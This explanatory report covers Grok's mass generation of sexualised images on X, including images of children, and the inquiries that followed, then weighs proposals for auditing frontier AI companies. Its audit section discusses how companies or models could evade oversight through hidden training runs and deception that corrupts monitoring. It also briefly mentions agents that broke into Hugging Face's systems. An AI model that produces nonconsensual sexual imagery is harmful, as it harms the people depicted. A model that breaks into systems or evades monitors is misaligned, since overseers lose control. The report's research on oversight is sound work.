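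Users on X could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. These requests became more common during December 2025. On 29 December X added a feature for editing real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

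*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy paper from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, lists safeguards that X had described in its EU risk assessments: automatic detection of banned content, labels for manipulated media, and digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images. A fingerprint can only match an image already in a database, so it would not catch a picture that Grok had just made.

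*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a nonprofit that studies online hate, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

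An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the sorting, and people checked every image that it identified as showing a child (Red Hot Cyber). The Center found 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table in which the Center scaled these counts up to everything Grok had posted, about 4.62 million images:

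12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 on X. Over 11 days, three million images is about 190 a minute.

Chance is a minor source of error in the larger figure, since a random sample of this size gives a margin of error of only about 30,000 at 95% confidence. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

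Mistakes in sorting matter more. The model had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of sexualised images it found. With that score, the true total could be as low as about 2.7 million, if the model found every sexualised image but nearly 10% of its flags were wrong, or as high as about 3.3 million, if all its flags were right but it missed nearly 10% of the sexualised images. For children, the manual check removed false alarms but could not recover images the model had missed, so that count is more likely to be too low.

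The total number of posts could also be wrong. If Grok actually posted 10% fewer images, every estimate would fall by 10%.

### Other counts of the same images

The Center campaigns against online hate and had already been in court with Musk, so a sceptical reader might want a second estimate. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's figure of three million also includes men and children. Its estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two studies largely agree.

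Two other counts each cover a single day. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes one by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes the other, from the detection company Copyleaks.

| Source of the estimate | Period | What it counted | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |
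| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 139 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 112 |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the posts it observed | 1 |

The Copyleaks figure is so low partly because the surge was only beginning, and partly because the company meant its estimate to be conservative and tried to count only nonconsensual images. Consent is hard to judge from a picture, which doesn't show whether the person agreed or was already wearing a swimsuit in the original photograph. The three larger estimates therefore measure how much sexualised material Grok posted, and some unknown part of it harmed nobody.

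*Grok Unleashed*, a study by AI Forensics, gives some indirect evidence about consent. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of Grok's images and used a Google model to describe them. According to its descriptions, 53% showed people in minimal clothing. A manual check of 100 images supported this figure, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Bouchaud looked through the images of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's share for children. The difference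 is too large to be due to chance, but the studies used different definitions, and Bouchaud's sample ended just as the surge began. Bouchaud did not scale the counts up and warned against generalising from them.

These studies covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) describes criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, xAI's separate image tool. Analysts found them through a dark web forum, and no sample of posts on X would have included them. The Grok account said users had made more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). If so, the public posts were well under 1% of Grok's output, and only xAI could have measured the rest.

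### What X changed

On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it. Days later, X said that it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

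After the changes, AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website.

Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in September that Grok was still generating banned content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. Neither of these later findings shows how often this happened, so they can't be compared with the January figures.

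### The official inquiries

On 26 January the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Services Act. It covers whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The inquiry had produced no decision by early December. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X could not leave it out of its reports. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to exclude their chatbots from their reports.

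Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had started an investigation two weeks earlier. Its powers let it examine X's internal systems, and it found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography, a problem that had little to do with Grok and that X then fixed. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include assessing the risk of such content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible penalties, including a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings by then, but aimed to publish an update before the end of the year.

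Some governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 12 January. French prosecutors and California's attorney general opened investigations, and India sent X a formal notice (Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*).

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images without consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It may not cover a picture altered to show a woman in a bikini, although the Center counted such pictures as sexualised.

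Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

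### What the people in the pictures obtained

The product changes protected people whom users would otherwise have targeted later, but they did nothing for a woman whose altered picture Grok had already posted on 3 January. The outside estimates couldn't help her much either, since her picture had only about a 1 in 231 chance of being in the Center's sample, and the Center counted images and did not try to find the people in them.

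Removal was slow at first. Bouchaud found most of the images still available on 2 January, after the Grok account had acknowledged the abuse. One woman quoted by Conger and colleagues resorted to telling the chatbot to delete a picture of her. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still online in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

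Victims who want damages have to sue, because a fine from Ofcom or the Commission would not compensate them. Several people have sued xAI, including a survivor of child sexual abuse who alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" made by Grok (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). In January AI Forensics concluded that victims had "no clear path to remedy", partly because European product liability rules had not been tested on AI-generated images.

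Criminal complaints have had more success against users. Techdirt reports that police arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them. This fits the company's position that responsibility lies with the user. Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and in July xAI sued a user. The position is partly reasonable, because these users chose their victims. But Grok made and published the images in response to simple requests, so xAI could have prevented them, which the owner of an ordinary photo-editing program could not have done.

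### The risks of assessing without an invitation

Musk sued the Center in 2023, claiming it broke the law by collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The American government has also imposed sanctions on Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, over that earlier research (Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*). A larger organisation might accept these risks, but a university researcher with a small grant may study something else, even if she would probably win in court.

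A company can also stop research without suing. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its work on sexualised images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). The violations behind the €120 million fine included restricting researchers' access to public data, and in July the EU accepted X's proposed measures to remedy them (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, with the American government's support (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

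Testing the chatbot directly carries different risks. An assessor who asks it for a forbidden image may break the provider's terms of service and lose her account. Making a sexualised image of a child is a crime in many countries, whatever the purpose.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. Because a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, the company could let universities or other independent bodies approve applicants, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

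These promises would have covered only some of the risks in the Grok case. A safe harbour for testing an AI model doesn't necessarily cover collecting posts from a social network, which is what Musk sued over. No company can promise protection from government sanctions or criminal law, so testing for child abuse images needs an exemption from legislators.

Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, but someone who finds that a chatbot undresses people in images may have nowhere suitable to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes who could be harmed. Companies would run programmes for receiving these reports, and a shared centre would pass them to other providers whose models might have the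 same flaw.

A shared centre for reporting flaws would be most useful when a company doesn't know about a flaw and would want to fix it. The Grok account had posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls on 28 December, the day before the new editing feature appeared, so a lack of reports was not xAI's main problem. The centre could still have warned other companies with similar tools, and a dated report would have given regulators evidence of what xAI knew.

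Open access for researchers also creates risks for the people they are trying to protect. To measure the abuse, a researcher has to copy intimate pictures of people who may want every copy destroyed, and someone could steal or misuse the collection. Both main studies also used other companies' AI models to sort the images, which can mean sending the pictures to those companies. Researchers can reduce these risks by deleting images after counting them, running the sorting model on their own computers and publishing only totals. AI Forensics kept the worst examples private and passed suspected images of minors to French regulators and a specialist reporting organisation.

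## Proposals for an AI auditing profession

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a profession of private auditors who would have access to unreleased models and the reasons for releasing them. Outsiders can't inspect these the way they could count the pictures that Grok posted in public. An accreditation scheme would test the auditors' skills, and a government-backed body would inspect their work.

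The paper came out alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that wants every leading AI company to undergo such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute will develop standards, build tools for auditors and run pilot audits, but does not aim to become a large audit firm.

Many of the people behind the proposal have an interest in it. Several authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as Apollo Research and Transluce. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. No single donor provides most of AVERI's money. Five AI companies have also offered it free use of their models. These interests don't refute the proposal, but they are a reason to check the authors' optimism about audits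 against other evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

A company could call itself "audited" after two weeks of tests or two years of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. A high level does not imply a favorable finding, since an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

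| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through black-box access, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
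| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training records, and staff in several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model, and any process or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
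| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company tells her. She might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one on sale. She can then report that the company's results hold up and that it followed its release procedure.

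An AAL-3 auditor observes major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 on the assumption that the company will cheat if it can. It is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. It estimates that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, but it calls these estimates very uncertain.

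They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage pilot among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later work on Anthropic's research speed doesn't fit the scale neatly, because it was as long as an AAL-2 audit and used the same kind of internal data, but addressed only one question.

The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An auditor can be right about the system she examined and wrong about the company's overall risk, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Anthropic's missing filters are an example, since an AAL-1 audit of the public product could have correctly found that the filters worked there.

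A sound conclusion can go out of date when a company adds a tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to become invalid when one of them changes. Anthropic's loosening of Claude Fable 5's biology filter would probably have triggered a new check under such a rule.

### Why the highest level is out of reach

In January, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if major investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

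The main obstacle is proving that the company has left nothing out. An employee can switch off a safeguard in a moment or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Auditors would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing, because otherwise the company could train a model they never see.

Suppose the computers at Larch, the hypothetical provider, perform 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in a year, and an auditor can account for 95% of them. The remaining 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> is twice the amount of training computation above which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its most strictly regulated class. The auditor therefore couldn't rule out that Larch had secretly trained a model using that much computation.

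Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a company used its computers as it claims, and on hardware that reports what it is running. These methods must become much more efficient before they can work on the largest models. They also have to run all the time, since proof that a company was honest one day doesn't show that it was honest the next. Auditors would also destroy sample chips to check them for tampering.

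Some of the more conventional remedies are possible now. Companies or governments could pay bounties to employees who reveal hidden computing, and embedded assessors could watch for changes from inside. Neither would give the near-certainty that AAL-4 requires.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better access does not help much if auditors have a reason to ignore what they see. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the regulator.

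The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. They could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

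The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
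- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, engineers also checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories kept soot and dust from their boilers within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed about 29% of readings. Many of their figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

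Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, emissions were also lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

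The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every factory under the new system, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

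Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system for auditing factory pollution had several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues want for AI, including certification that auditors could lose. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, who still filed false reports. This is a strong reason to doubt that accreditation alone will make AI auditors independent.

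The repeat checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, an engineer could return about ten days later, take the same measurement and compare it with a fixed limit. Nobody can measure an AI model's risk this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors disagreed, the body would know something was wrong, but they could also agree because they had made the same mistake.

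An oversight body could occasionally run auditing games, giving auditors a model with a planted flaw and checking whether they find and report it. This would test the auditors' skill, but perhaps not their willingness to criticise a real client.

Randomly assigning auditors to AI companies would also be difficult. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of those specialise in one kind of danger. A new auditor would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in complex fields such as finance and suggest assignments of more than a year.

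The biggest difference is enforcement. Gujarat's factories could not choose another auditor, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI company that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly three in ten factories filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

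The results from Gujarat bear on four ways of organising an AI auditing profession.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private firms | The company | The company | Auditors want repeat business |
| Nonprofit evaluators | The company and the evaluator agree | Donors | The company can withdraw access |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover |
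| A public body that assigns auditors | The public body | A levy on AI companies | It needs a law and may face political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Private firms could expand this workforce fastest. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with specialist certificates in fields such as biosecurity, as well as training academics to work on audits. The large accounting firms could supply staff, experience with confidential records and established rules on conflicts of interest. One lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it did not do itself.

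Accountants have already entered the field through the EU's platform audits, where they mostly checked procedures and avoided judging algorithms. They have a commercial reason to favour compulsory audits, especially complicated ones, and may also hope to sell advice to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to be strictly separate from consulting.

Nonprofits avoid the fee but still need access, though some depend on it less than others. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Such a loss would threaten the existence of evaluators that specialise in testing unreleased models.

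Insurers have good reason to want accurate risk assessments, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But if Larch's policy pays out at most $500 million, its insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million accident. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from coverage altogether, which also removes their reason to check for those harms.

A public body that assigned private auditors and paid them from a levy would come closest to the Gujarat reform. A levy of 0.01% of revenue on a company that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $2 million, enough to pay for an AAL-2 audit at the lower end of the cost estimates. The body would need protection from politicians who wanted to favour or punish a particular company, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint the oversight body's board.

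They do not recommend any of these payment models, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026. In America, the companies still choose their own auditors, and the White House accord sets no qualifications for them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, says that outside assessment is valuable "in appropriate contexts", which would let companies decide when to have it.

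### AEF-1 and the inspection of auditors

The profession has one early standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by METR, Transluce, AVERI and five other organisations, wrote it to set minimum terms for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and their pay can't depend on the result. They also choose their own methods and criteria. The standard covers disclosure of who did the work, what they examined, and what limits they faced on access and publication.

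These terms help readers judge an evaluation, but they don't guarantee a good one. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter, more detailed one. For now, compliance with AEF-1 depends largely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

For the longer term, Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, repeat some audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their credentials. They also want careful legal protection for auditors, because a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if an AI company could sue it over an honest but damaging report.

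Proponents of an AI auditing profession acknowledge that standards can make audits worse. Once a company knows exactly what an auditor will measure, it can improve its results without improving safety. Standards also take years to revise, while AI can change in months. They propose keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change, which gives auditors more room for judgement but makes the inspectors' job harder.

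### Whether there is enough to verify

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much discussion of auditing and verification is premature. She accepts that outsiders could usefully do both, but on the risk of people losing control of AI, she thinks companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

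Researchers also don't yet have an agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, so an auditor can't settle that question.

Cotra wants outsiders to produce evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers might still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they would not have to accept their judgement on every difficult question. Public evidence would also let AI companies learn from one another, since legal constraints and competition make it hard for them to share details privately. It would let scientists who don't profit from faster development join the debate, and it would expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

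Brundage and colleagues had conceded some of this in January, writing that companies' claims are often too vague to check. But they expect demand for audits to push companies towards more precise claims. They also argue that publication isn't enough, because some evidence has to stay confidential.

The experience of METR, where Cotra works, supports both sides. Six weeks after her essay, METR published a redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Cotra would have wanted the public to be able to weigh the evidence that was redacted, but METR itself could weigh it only because it had private access.

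Her objection is strongest against an auditor who certifies that a model won't escape human control, and much weaker for ordinary factual claims. If Larch says that its filter runs on every product, an auditor can check that without any new science. Anthropic's filter gap was a failure of this ordinary kind.

### Which harms the audits would cover

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring audits as one that may have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

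Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people use words such as "audit", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. A company can therefore pay for a brief test and get the reputation of a full audit. It gains even more if the law protects audited companies from lawsuits.

Brundage and colleagues share the last concern and say that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The assurance levels partly address the problem of vague language, since auditors would have to state what they examined and how confident they were.

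Their answer on neglected harms is less complete. They propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm.

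That covers more than the catastrophic dangers in Anthropic's risk reports, and it includes sexual images made without consent. But the test partly depends on what counts as significant, and a database can only include incidents that somebody noticed and reported. For example, an applicant whom software unfairly ranks low may never find out.

The proposal also covers only companies that develop frontier models, not those that only build products on them. Brundage and colleagues reply that improving a model helps everyone who uses products based on it, and that separate checks should cover particular uses. This is reasonable, but the rejected applicant would then need a second kind of audit, which the proposal does not provide.

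### Giving affected people a say

One way to find neglected harms is to let the people who suffer them help decide what auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues' proposals would allow this to a limited extent. Many members of the oversight body's board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and public standards would draw on a wide range of interested groups. A disability organisation or a trade union could qualify, but so could people with no connection to those harmed.

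A stronger version would let such groups put questions on the auditor's list and require her to explain any she left out. The EU's AI Act comes close by letting equality bodies request technical tests of high-risk systems.

The cases so far suggest that people outside the company can change what an audit finds. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept discarding users' choice of recommendations, a problem that EY's audit did not mention. FTI concluded that X was giving researchers the data access they were entitled to, but the European Commission, which also looked at what happened to researchers, found that it was not. Hugging Face noticed that agents had broken into its systems before OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

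These cases don't compare the same audit with and without affected people's help, so they can't show how often that help would matter. A regulator could test this with a randomized trial, much as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution auditors. It could give some audits, chosen at random, a panel of affected people with the power to add questions, then count the serious problems that auditors found and companies fixed in each group.

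Even a good panel would miss some people. People can volunteer only if they know that an AI system has harmed them, and an applicant rejected by one may blame her own qualifications. Auditors would therefore still have to look for harms that nobody has complained about. Panel members would also need pay for their time and access to enough confidential material to ask useful questions.
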